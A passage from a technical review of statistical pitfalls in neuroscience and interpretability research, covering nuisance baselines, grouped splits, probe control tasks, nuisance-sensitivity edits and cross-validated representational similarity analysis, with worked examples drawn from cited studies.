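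The last column overstates the models' disadvantage because picking the best control inflates its score, just as picking the best layer does. With nine equally good controls and independent errors, the best would exceed the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Comparisons with one type of control at a time don't have this bias. Jia shows five of these. The model was still no better than the control on average in four of them, and it was ahead by 0.002 in the fifth, which used time-shifted features.

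Jia checked that the analysis could find a real effect by adding an artificial signal to simulated recordings, and recovered the signal when it was strong. However, the strength needed for reliable detection can't be converted into an effect size for real recordings. The correlations are so close to zero that we can't tell whether the language models add nothing or the analysis is too insensitive to detect what they add. The controls would be more informative on recordings that the models clearly predict.

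### Errors in the measure itself

A joint model has more weights to fit, so it can overfit and do worse on test data than one of its parts. This makes Ω too high. Suppose the network alone scores 0.030, the baseline 0.020 and the joint model only 0.025. Then Ω is 83%, although the network alone beats the baseline by 0.010. Hadidi and colleagues correct for this by never letting the joint score fall below the network's own. Here, this raises the joint score to 0.030 and lowers Ω to 67%. But if the joint model would have scored 0.040 with more data, Ω should be 33%, and the correction can't recover that. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting may still put large networks at a disadvantage, so the figures of over 80% and 85% may be somewhat too high.

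The percentage of significant voxels has a different weakness, low power. Call the network's addition to R² in one voxel g. In units where the variance of the response is 1, the squared errors of the two models then differ by g on average, with a standard deviation of about 2√g. For n independent sentences, the expected t statistic is

t ≈ ½ √(n g)

The group mean gain in the 2024 analysis was 0.0077. With 384 sentences, a gain of that size gives a t of about 0.9. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a t of about 1.65, which would take a gain of 0.028, close to everything GPT2-XL explains in an average voxel. Correcting for thousands of voxels raises the threshold further. So although 3.4% of voxels improved significantly, most of the others could also have improved slightly.

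When the network explains almost no variance, Ω becomes unstable because R²(N) is in the denominator. If R²(N) is 0.001 and the network adds 0.0002, Ω is 80%. An error of 0.0005 in the joint score changes Ω to 30% or 130%, depending on its sign. GPT2-XL predicts Blank2014 at about chance level, so the Ω of nearly 100% there is little evidence of what the model and the baseline share. Reporting all three R² values alongside Ω lets readers see when this happens.

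Unequal numbers of features can bias the comparison in either direction, because a larger set can fit more patterns but also overfits more easily. A researcher can penalise the sets separately and can also make them equal in size. *Reason to Play* reduced every model to the same number of components before fitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which predicts fMRI responses from the latents of sparse autoencoders, compared its semantic features with random sets containing the same number of features and with random sets matched for total variance.

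The number of features can be misleading when the features are correlated. That study has about 6,700 semantic features but estimates their effective number at about 1,200, using the participation ratio. This ratio equals the number of features if all are uncorrelated and equally variable, and 1 if all are copies of each other.

### A baseline that reverses the result

How much a network adds also depends on how well the researcher builds the baseline. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, show this with fMRI from two people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. They measured how much a vision network's features add to those of a written description of the same photograph. The descriptions were either captions of about 10 words or narratives of about 41 words, and a language model turned each one into a vector.

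In brain areas that respond to places, vision added more beyond one caption than beyond a narrative. The difference was 0.012 for one person and 0.015 for the other, in correlations scaled by the noise ceiling. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions to match the length of a narrative, the result reversed, with differences of −0.031 and −0.023. The photographs, brain responses and vision features were the same in both comparisons. The first result alone therefore does not establish that narratives capture more of the visual information in these areas.

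To find the cause, they split each difference into a change in the joint score and a change in the score of the text alone. The text-only part was larger in every brain area they tested. So most of the apparent change in the contribution of vision came from a change in how well the text alone predicted the brain.

Nadolskis and colleagues acknowledge that matching the length did not isolate its effect, because four captions also come from four writers and repeat each other. Comparisons between brain areas or models can have the same problem. If a baseline fits one area better than another, the network's unique contribution can differ between the areas even if the network represents both equally well.

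### Confounders, mediators and proxies

Even with an accurate estimate of the shared variance, we can't decide whether to remove it without knowing how the nuisance variable is related to the process under study.

A confounder affects both the network's activations and the brain recording without being part of the process being studied, so removing its effect is correct. In the podcast recordings of Antonello and colleagues, time since the start of a story was a confounder, because it changed the length of the network's context while the brain signal drifted.

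A mediator is a step through which the process affects the recording. If unexpected words make people read more slowly, and slower reading changes the brain signal, then reading time is a mediator. Controlling for reading time removes part of the effect of unexpected words on the signal.

A proxy correlates with the process that drives the response but doesn't itself cause the response. Feghhi and colleagues think the rise in activity over a sentence in Fedorenko2016 probably reflects the construction of the sentence's meaning. If so, word position may be a proxy. It would predict the response because readers have usually built up more of the meaning by the seventh word than by the second.

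Controlling for a mediator or proxy in this way is called over-control, and Ω can't detect it. For example, a network might perfectly represent the accumulated meaning of a sentence and nothing else, and the electrodes might respond only to that meaning. If accumulated meaning has a correlation of 0.9 with word position, the positional baseline explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance that the network explains. Ω is then 81%, even though the network represents exactly what the brain represents. In the real data, Feghhi and colleagues found that word position accounts for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explains, but a network that only tracks position could produce the same figure.

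If the shared variance can't be attributed, a researcher can report a range. For the 384 sentences of Pereira2018, contextual processing contributes between 0.0077 to GPT2-XL's score, if none of the shared variance is due to it, and 0.0315, if all of it is. The lower figure could still be too high, because it includes the effect of any nuisance that the baseline misses.

### Designs that break the correlation

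A better way to resolve the ambiguity is to choose stimuli in which the nuisance and the process vary separately. Participants in Fedorenko2016 also read lists of nonwords, where each item has a position but there is no sentence meaning to build up. If activity rises over sentences and stays flat over the nonword lists, position alone can't explain the rise.

Randomising stimulus order removes only some correlations. Shuffling the passages in Pereira2018 kept topics from being tied to particular times in the session, but the sentences within each passage stayed in order, so a sentence's position in its passage remained correlated with its content. Shuffling the sentences too would remove this correlation, but it would make the passages incoherent, and readers might process them differently. A researcher could instead write passages in which the same sentence makes sense as the second sentence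 of one and the fourth of another.

Matched stimuli hold the nuisance constant, as Tuckute2024 does for length by using six-word sentences, but it is hard to match everything at once. Nadolskis and colleagues replaced the content words in their descriptions with unrelated words, keeping the length, the grammatical words and the position of each content word. A difference between captions and narratives remained in areas that respond to faces and bodies, so something other than the original words can cause it. Even the number of determiners, such as "the" and "a", predicted activity in place areas, with a correlation of about 0.15 relative to the noise ceiling.

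Removing the correlation also makes the estimates more precise. If a network feature has a correlation of 0.9 with position, only 19% of its variance is independent of position. The researcher needs about five times as many samples to estimate its weight as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. The features depend only on the stimuli, so researchers can calculate these correlations before recording anyone and change the texts if they are too high.

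## Splits and baselines for probes of language models

The samples used to probe a language model are often related, as brain scans are, although scanner drift and the slow blood response don't affect them. Tokens in the same text share much of their context, so they tend to have similar activations. A probe can exploit this similarity just as an encoding model exploits the similarity between neighbouring scans.

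### Random labels on 100 texts

Suppose we have 100 texts of 200 tokens each, and we toss a coin for each text to give all its tokens the label +1 or −1. The labels have nothing to do with the texts, so a valid test should give an accuracy of about 50%.

Suppose the researcher trains the probe on a random 80% of the 20,000 tokens and tests it on the rest. For each test token, the training set contains about 160 tokens from the same text, all with the same label, so the probe can predict the label just by identifying the text.

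A linear probe can do this if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. Suppose each token's activations are the sum of a vector uᵢ, which all tokens in text i share, and a part specific to the token. The probe then needs weights w for which

uᵢ · w = yᵢ for every text i

where yᵢ is the text's label. For a layer of GPT2-XL, this is a system of 100 equations with 1,600 unknowns. It has an exact solution for any set of labels, as long as no text's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

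The token-specific parts add noise to the probe's score. If the shared and token-specific parts are both random and independent across units, and the shared part makes up 20% of the variance, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.52. The correct scores are 1 and −1 and the cut-off is 0, so the probe classifies about 97% of the test tokens correctly. If the shared part makes up a third of the variance, accuracy is above 99%.

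A grouped split puts all the tokens of a text in either the training set or the test set. The test texts then have new vectors and new coin tosses, so the expected accuracy is 50%. The measured accuracy still varies by chance, and it varies more than it would if the tokens were independent, because predictions for tokens from the same text tend to be right or wrong together. With a 20% shared part and five folds, the standard deviation is roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for 20,000 independent tokens. A significance test should therefore use the text as its unit, rather than the token.

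Random labels are also an easy check on a real analysis. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Each human original and the AI texts derived from it formed a group, and he held out whole groups. When he shuffled the labels within groups, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.50. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.50 is chance. A higher score would have revealed a leak in the procedure.

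### Sources, templates and regions

Different texts can also be related, for example because they share an author, a template or a topic. How much a probe gains from recognising such a group depends on how the labels are distributed within it. In the coin-toss example, every token in a text had the same label, so recognising the text was enough to predict the label.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, arranged part of their data in the opposite way. They tested whether a language model's activations reveal what a request would require of an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, has to process the information, and has to change something in the outside world, such as a booking. The three yes-or-no answers define eight classes. The researchers generated 210 families of requests, each with one request from every class about the same broad scenario.

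Recognising a request's family doesn't help a probe on these data. If a shuffled split held out one of a family's eight requests, then for each of the three questions, four of the other seven would have the opposite answer, so a probe that relied on the family would tend to be wrong. Choo and colleagues still kept families together, and they reserved five of the 25 domains for testing.

The other half of their training data lacks this protection, because some classes come mainly from one benchmark. For example, the requests that need processing but no outside information or action are arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, so a probe could identify the class by the style of the problems. Part of the test set comes from different benchmarks, but changing the benchmark removes a stylistic cue only if the new one has a different style, and the replacement for GSM8K is MATH, another collection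 of mathematics problems.

A grouped split also tests only whether a probe works on new groups of the same kind. In Laubrock's study, probes typically reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on held-out newspaper segments. But when he applied newspaper-trained probes of two Gemma models to short chat messages, the median AUROC was about 0.37, well below chance. Properties that indicate AI text in a newspaper can indicate human text in a chat, so these probes did not detect a general sign of AI authorship.

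For continuous labels such as locations, the group may be a region. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict places' coordinates from the activations for their names. With a shuffled split, a probe could identify a city's country and predict the average location of that country's training cities. If differences between countries account for 90% of the variance in longitude, this gives an R² of 0.90 without any information about where a city lies within its country.

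Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also held out whole blocks, such as a country or a US state. Predictions got worse but stayed better than chance. A probe that only detected the names of the training countries would have failed this test. However, the network may represent neighbouring countries similarly because they share languages or history, which would help a probe locate a country left out of training.

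The same rules apply when an encoding model predicts an artificial unit's activation from features of the text. Suppose differences between texts account for 30% of the variance in the activation, and the features describe each text's topic in detail. With a shuffled split, the regression can learn each text's average activation and reach an R² of up to 0.30, even if the unit doesn't respond to topics. Artificial units have no measurement noise, but the part of their activation that the features don't describe can still be similar throughout a text. Running the network on more texts takes little effort, so holding out entire sources is easier than in a brain study.

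### Control tasks and selectivity

Even with a clean split, a probe may learn the task instead of reading an answer that the network has already computed. To address this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these tags, so the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag.

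"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Probes with a hidden layer often did well on both, so their high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about the network. Linear probes were more selective. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the idea to position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the activations at each token of the chain into a second run, in which they had told the model to answer immediately. They labelled a token's activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't.

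They trained linear probes to predict this label for 25 reasoning tasks and two models. They held out whole questions because activations within a chain are strongly correlated. Position was still a possible nuisance, because activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often. A probe could estimate how far along the chain a token is and predict the usual success rate there.

Their first control task, the origin control, gives each position in the chain a random label that is the same for all questions. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising positions. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them between questions at the same position. If 30 of 100 questions have a recovering token at position 10, a random 30 questions are labelled as having one there after shuffling. A probe can then only learn how the success rate changes along the chain.

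| Model | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, origin control | AUROC, within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control is more relevant to the real task because it measures how much the actual success rates help. These rates raise AUROC only slightly above 0.5, so position explains little of the original score. Selectivity on this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

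The shuffling also removes differences between questions, which position doesn't explain. If nearly all the tokens in some easy questions recover the answer, a probe could succeed by recognising those questions, and this would count towards selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this. The next word may also be a nuisance. The copied activations come from late layers, so a token just before the answer may recover it simply because the model is about to write it. The probe might then detect only that a number or a letter comes next. The higher success rate early in the chain suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but a baseline built from the tokens would show how much it contributes.

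### Elapsed time and pixels in video models

For probes of video models, researchers also have to rule out time and the images themselves as explanations for a probe's accuracy. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) asked whether models that answer questions about videos represent whether the evidence needed for the answer has appeared yet. They took the labels from timestamps in the datasets and held out whole videos.

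When Ben-Ami and colleagues took all their "not ready" clips from before the evidence, later clips were usually "ready", and a baseline that used only elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.950. When they also sampled clips from after the evidence, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.527, while probes of seven models still had AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.905.

Sampling can't solve the problem if every clip starts at the beginning of the video. Such clips get longer as the evidence arrives, so time remains informative and the probe has to predict better than time alone. Ben-Ami and colleagues also trained a probe on the image vectors that enter the first layer of the language model, to measure what the images reveal before the model combines them with the question.

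| Data | Elapsed time | Image vectors | Probe of later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA, growing clips | 0.633 | 0.544 | 0.733 |
| ST-Evidence, growing clips | 0.628 | 0.552 | 0.722 |
| ST-Evidence-Gen, growing clips | 0.722 | 0.651 | 0.827 |
| Oops!, short clips of fixed length | 0.527 | 0.654 | 0.874 |

On the growing clips, the probe beats elapsed time by about 0.10, much less than it beats chance. On the Oops! clips, the images are a stronger nuisance baseline than elapsed time. A single baseline that combined time and images would be a harder test, because each may contain information that the other lacks.

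### Words, prompts and input embeddings

For text, the simplest baseline is a classifier that counts words. Laubrock compared his probes of authorship with classifiers that used single words and word pairs. On the short chats, the word classifier had an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with a median of 0.83 for probes two thirds of the way through the network. A probe on the average of the text's input embeddings (the token vectors before the first layer) scored about 0.85. On the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, the word classifiers were nearly perfect.

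These probes therefore give no evidence that language models compute anything special about authorship. This doesn't undermine Laubrock's main argument that the models' own answers failed to use readily available information. For that argument, it doesn't matter whether the information is in the words or emerges in later layers. To support the claim that the network computes authorship, a probe would have to predict it better than the words alone do.

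For Llama 3.1 8B, Choo and colleagues' probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of the main test requests. The best text baseline, which used words and short sequences of characters, scored 86.0%. A baseline on embeddings from E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, scored 84.1%. Both baselines were much closer to the probes' score than to the 12.5% expected from guessing, so wording alone explains most of the probes' success.

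To separate the two further, Choo and colleagues tested 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but already includes the requested number. The probe's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points to 60.5%, while the best baseline's fell to 38.6%. The probe's larger lead supports their claim that it uses more information than these baselines do, but its drop in accuracy means it must also rely considerably on misleading cues.

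Wording isn't entirely a nuisance when the question is whether a request changes something, because the labelling rule depends on the explicit verbs. "Find a hotel" counts as no change, even if the person plans to book one later. A probe that recognises verbs of action is therefore using what defines the label, not a shortcut. The probe's lead over the word baselines may partly come from verbs that weren't in the baselines' 1,600 training requests but that the language model had already learned.

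Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked whether refusals and wrong answers could be predicted from a model's activations before its first word, and built a series of baselines from the prompt. In his 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its training data ended. Nearly all of these questions mention a year, so a probe could predict many refusals from the year.

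The baselines used the words of the question, simple numerical features such as its length, its subject area, and its category, which reflects its expected difficulty. Kazei scored each probe by its margin over the strongest baseline. For predicting refusals, the margin was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, it was 2.4 points. The Llama margin and the 2.4-point margin were both within the variation between folds. Small margins are even less convincing because he picked the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

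He generated the questions from templates, and 330 of the questions came from four files written to provoke refusals. He split the questions into folds at random, balancing only the classes, so a probe could learn which templates tend to lead to refusals. The word baseline can learn this too, so the probe's margin over it offers some protection, but only to the extent that both recognise templates equally well. Holding out whole templates would be a safer test.

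### Baselines that can't beat chance

A baseline is informative only if the nuisance could have raised its score. Researchers often probe the activations at the last token of a prompt and compare later layers with layer 0, the input embeddings. But prompts usually end in the same token, such as the colon after "Answer". In models that add positional information only inside their layers, that token's input embedding is identical for every prompt, so a probe trained on it can't do better than chance, whatever the labels are.

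Suppose the label is whether a text contains the word "clarinet". A layer-0 probe at the last token has an AUROC of 0.5. A few layers later, that token's activations contain information from the rest of the text, and a probe may score close to 1. The label depends only on the text's wording, though the increase can look like evidence that the network computed something. Averaging the input embeddings over the whole text, as Laubrock did, gives a layer-0 baseline that can detect the word.

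Ben-Ami and colleagues point out that their layer-0 score at the last token is at chance because of the architecture, and they use the image vectors as the measured baseline instead. In another test, all baselines that ignore the question are at chance by design. They took two questions about the same video and two clips, each of which contained the evidence for only one of the questions:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
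|---|---|---|
| Question A | ready | not ready |
| Question B | not ready | ready |

A score based only on the clip is the same for both questions, so it can't separate ready from not ready, and neither can a score based only on the question. The design makes these nuisances useless to the probe as well, so measuring the baselines adds no evidence. Across 1,208 such sets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.727. Changing the question while keeping the frames identical moved the score in the right direction in 66.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

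The design doesn't rule out simple matching between question and clip. If question A mentions a cup and only clip 1 shows one, the probe might detect the cup, even if the frames don't yet show what the person does with it. A baseline that matches the question's words to objects in the frames could score above chance, so comparing the probe with it would be informative.

### How the size of a baseline changes the margin

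When a baseline's score is subtracted from a probe's to remove a nuisance, the result also depends on how many features the baseline has. Braun (2026) found this in *Excess Separability* while developing a test for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions. The test trains a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen. The two sets may also differ in wording, so he compared the probe with a baseline built from surface features.

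He simulated activations with 96 dimensions for two sets of questions that differed only in surface features, so there was no contamination to detect. The nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The larger baselines did worse because it is harder to find the useful direction among more features. Suppose two classes have means a distance D apart, every feature has independent noise with variance 1, and the classifier uses the difference between the class means in n training texts, half from each class. That difference has an estimation error with variance 4/n in each of the p features, so its expected squared length is D² + 4p/n, of which only D² is signal. On new texts, the classes are separated along the estimated direction by about

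D² / √(D² + 4p/n)

standard deviations. With D = 1 and n = 400, this gives accuracies of about 64%, 59% and 56% for 96, 400 and 1,200 features, close to Braun's results. The surface difference is equally large in every case. The probe appears to find something extra only because the baseline has become worse at finding what both could use.

Word counts often have many more dimensions than the activations they are compared with. Kazei's probe reduces the activations to 16 components, while his word baseline has a column for every word, so the baseline's score may understate how much information the words contain. His smaller baselines avoid this problem but contain less information. A joint regression on both sets of features doesn't solve the problem either, because it can use the network's compact features to get surface information that the baseline fails to extract.

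One remedy is to train the text baseline on more labelled texts, which doesn't require running the network, and check whether its score keeps rising. Braun avoided the problem by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. He gave the layers weights that add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer has no effect. This kept false positives below 3% in the same simulation, but the test would miss contamination that a network represents equally well in every layer.

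It also required a correction for surface differences that are easier to detect in some layers than in others. In four audits of deliberately contaminated models, the estimate of this correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the statistic did under the null hypothesis. Significance tests should include the error in baselines, since they are estimates too. When Braun included the uncertainty in the correction, one result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

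### Editing only the nuisance

Researchers can also test a probe by changing the nuisance in a text and seeing whether the probe's score moves. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't reveal this. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review is positive about the service and 0 if it is negative, and let N be the same for the food. Suppose a probe of service has the score

s = T + 0.8 N

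The four kinds of review score 0, 0.8, 1 and 1.8. Every review with good service scores higher than every review with bad service, so the AUROC is 1. But changing only the opinion about the food moves the score by 0.8, which is 80% as much as changing only the opinion about the service.

Klein used this ratio as the measure of nuisance sensitivity:

sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) / (difference in average score between T = 1 and T = 0)

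The sign is positive if the score moves towards the class that usually occurs with the new value of N in the training data. He computed the difference in the denominator on data in which T and N were uncorrelated.

He studied Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings, fitting 70 ordinary linear probes for each model in each setting. The probes covered seven layers, three fitting methods and various amounts of regularisation. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of the training texts. The table compares only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

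| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person, such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The food opinion has the largest effect, moving Qwen's service score by more than half the gap between the classes for every equivalent probe. The relative differences between probes are larger for gender, where the most sensitive Qwen probe is more than four times as sensitive as the least sensitive one. AUROC did not reliably identify the less sensitive probes, since its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

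People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the rest. In the biographies, the model changed the person's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Two further language-model checks filtered out edits that changed the target or damaged the text. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

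In the original product reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is equally common in both. Yet when the two settings had the same artificial correlation in their training data, the probes were more sensitive to first-person wording. So the probes' sensitivity came from the correlation in their training data, whether or not that correlation exists in ordinary reviews.

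A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the activations are Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are the directions for the target and the nuisance. If N agrees with T in a share ρ of the training texts, the difference between the class means is

u + (2ρ − 1) v

If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, a probe that uses this difference has a sensitivity of 2ρ − 1. This is 0.8 at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 0.5, where T and N are uncorrelated. But if the directions overlap, the probe is still sensitive at ρ = 0.5, because a change along v also moves the activations along u.

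Klein found both effects. With uncorrelated training data, the average shift was within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first person. For the restaurant reviews, it was smaller than before but still 0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen, and the directions for food and service overlapped strongly. Shifts in opposite directions also cancelled out across reviews, so the signed average was only 0.07, while the typical absolute change was 0.25. Uncorrelated training data therefore removed most of the consistent shift in one direction, but not all sensitivity to the nuisance.

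When balanced training data aren't available, choosing the probe differently can help. Klein picked the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts in which target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service but criticise the food. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. He also tried adding probes that he fitted after removing the nuisance direction. The figures below are for Qwen with correlated training data.

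| Target and nuisance | Sensitivity, most accurate probe | Sensitivity, best probe on disagreeing texts | Same, with nuisance-removed probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

With the nuisance-removed probes included, the average drop in AUROC was at most 0.007. A probe chosen this way can still be sensitive to unlabelled nuisances.

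The edits are the weakest part of the experiment. The two judging models often disagreed, and only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits passed both. Including all the restaurant edits raised the upper end of Qwen's range among near-best probes from 0.89 to 1.15, so the filter affects the size of the restaurant results. Two other language models read a sample of accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as faulty, for example because the opinion had become stronger or weaker. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes the negation but may also change the sentiment, and a good probe of sentiment should then respond.

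Klein tested only linear probes of two fairly small models, mostly on activations averaged over the text. His edits show what in the input affects the probe's score, but they don't show whether the network uses the same information.

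## Splits and baselines for representational similarity

Nuisance variables can make two systems look similar under representational similarity analysis (RSA), even though RSA, unlike encoding models and probes, fits no weights.

One measure of the distance between two stimuli is one minus the correlation between their activity patterns. The researcher puts the distances for all pairs into one table per system, with a row and a column for each stimulus, then correlates the two tables, counting each pair once. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that this requires no mapping between voxels and network units.

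Plain RSA has no training set, so there is no train-test split to get wrong. However, sentences that a participant reads seconds apart share noise, which makes the distances between them smaller in the brain's table. Distances within a passage are also small in the network's table, because the sentences share a topic.

### Four passages of four sentences

Suppose a study uses four passages of four sentences each. The 16 sentences form 120 pairs, 24 of them within a passage. The two distance tables share only a passage effect, which lowers within-passage distances by 1. Every distance in both tables also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

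A fifth of the pairs are within a passage, so the passage effect has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16. The noise has a variance of 0.4², which is also 0.16. The expected correlation between the tables is therefore about

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5

A standard test that treats the 120 pairs as independent would give a p-value below one in a million, although the tables share only passage membership. Dropping the 24 within-passage pairs leaves only the independent noise, so the expected correlation is zero.

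Noise alone can make sentences from the same passage look more similar than sentences from different passages. Suppose the voxels don't respond to the sentences at all and their noise has a variance of 1. The average squared difference per voxel between two sentences is then 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the noise for one sentence and the noise for the other. If ρ is 0.5 within a passage and 0 between passages, the distance is 1 within a passage and 2 between passages, a gap of 1.

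The effect on the correlation depends on the fraction of pairs that share the nuisance. In the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018, each passage has three or four sentences, so only about 1% of pairs come from the same passage. With the same gap and noise, the correlation would be about 0.06. Sentence position is potentially a bigger problem, because at least a quarter of the pairs in that experiment have the same position. In the small example, 24 of the 96 pairs from different passages have the same position. If the distances for these pairs are also lower by 1 in both tables, the tables correlate at 0.54 even after the researcher drops every within-passage pair.

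### Similarity created by the timing of a task

In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found that the analysis itself can also create a pattern in the table of similarities. They used data from a decision-making experiment with 16 conditions, each of which could be followed only by certain others. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the conditions formed three clusters that matched these rules, as they would if the region represented the structure of the task. But the same analysis of white noise produced a table that explained 84% of the variance in the similarities between conditions in the real data.

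The clusters in the noise came from the regression that estimates a brain pattern for each condition. The blood response to an event typically lasts more than 12 seconds, so the responses to successive events overlap, and the regression has to divide the signal between them. If the predicted response curves of two conditions have the same size and an overlap c, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), then white noise produces errors in the two estimated patterns with a correlation of −c, because attributing too much of the signal to one condition leaves too little for the other. With 16 conditions that follow each other in regular ways, these errors form a pattern that reflects the order of the task.

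Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues took recordings of people at rest, treated them as if the people had been doing the task, and used the raw scan from 6 seconds after each imaginary event. The similarities were again far from random, and the timing of the task and the autocorrelation of the noise together predicted 51% of their variance.

Pereira2018 could have similar errors. Its sentences were 8 seconds apart and appeared in the same order within a passage in every repetition, so responses to the same neighbouring sentences overlapped each time.

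### Distances across separate runs

One remedy is to compute each distance from two scanning runs with independent noise. Let δ be the true difference between the brain patterns for two stimuli, and let e₁ and e₂ be the noise in that difference in each run. The ordinary squared distance from one run is too large on average, because it includes the squared noise:

E‖δ + e₁‖² = ‖δ‖² + E‖e₁‖²

Multiplying the differences from the two runs removes this term:

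E[(δ + e₁) · (δ + e₂)] = ‖δ‖²

The crossnobis distance (cross-validated squared Mahalanobis distance) averages this product over all pairs of runs, after a rescaling that makes the noise equal and uncorrelated across voxels. *Representational models*, which compares RSA with encoding models, rates it as more reliable and easier to interpret than other distances. If two stimuli evoke the same pattern, the crossnobis values scatter around zero and are often negative. In the example where the voxels contained only noise, the expected distance would be zero both within and between passages, so the gap would disappear.

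Crossnobis requires each stimulus to appear in at least two runs, so it doesn't work for a story that people hear only once. It also removes only what differs between runs, so if a voxel responds more strongly to the last sentence of a passage in every run, that will still affect the distances.

Cai and colleagues point out that correlating patterns across runs also underestimates the correlations, because noise still increases the standard deviations in the denominator. When the signal is weak, a condition can even look less similar to itself than to another condition.

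Cai and colleagues instead proposed Bayesian RSA, which estimates the similarities from the scans without first estimating a pattern for each condition. It models autocorrelated noise and fluctuations that many voxels share. They tested it by adding a known signal to resting-state recordings. Bayesian RSA recovered the true similarities better than cross-run RSA when the signal was weak, but worse at the highest signal levels. It also worked with a single run.

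Some bias remained when the signal was very weak, and averaging over more simulated participants didn't remove it. Bayesian RSA also fits parameters, so it can overfit. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether it predicts a held-out run better than a model with no response to the task, so it still needs a test set.

### Excluding pairs and adding nuisance tables

A simpler remedy is to leave out the pairs most likely to share noise. *Re-expression of CA1 and entorhinal activity patterns preserves temporal context memory*, a study of memory for images, compared only presentations from different runs. *Mapping sequence structure in the human lateral entorhinal cortex* left out pairs from the same block of a picture-viewing task.

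With two equally long runs, excluding the within-run pairs discards about half the table. In *Differential Mnemonic Contributions of Cortical Representations during Encoding and Retrieval*, one phase of the experiment had only two runs, so the researchers kept all the pairs. Instead, they built a table of how close in time the two trials in each pair were and regressed it out of the brain's similarities.

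This is a nuisance table, the RSA equivalent of a nuisance baseline. A researcher can build one for any nuisance variable, for example from the difference in position or length between two sentences. The partial correlation then measures how well the brain's table B and the network's table N agree beyond the nuisance table Z:

r(B,N | Z) = (r(B,N) − r(B,Z) r(N,Z)) / √((1 − r(B,Z)²)(1 − r(N,Z)²))

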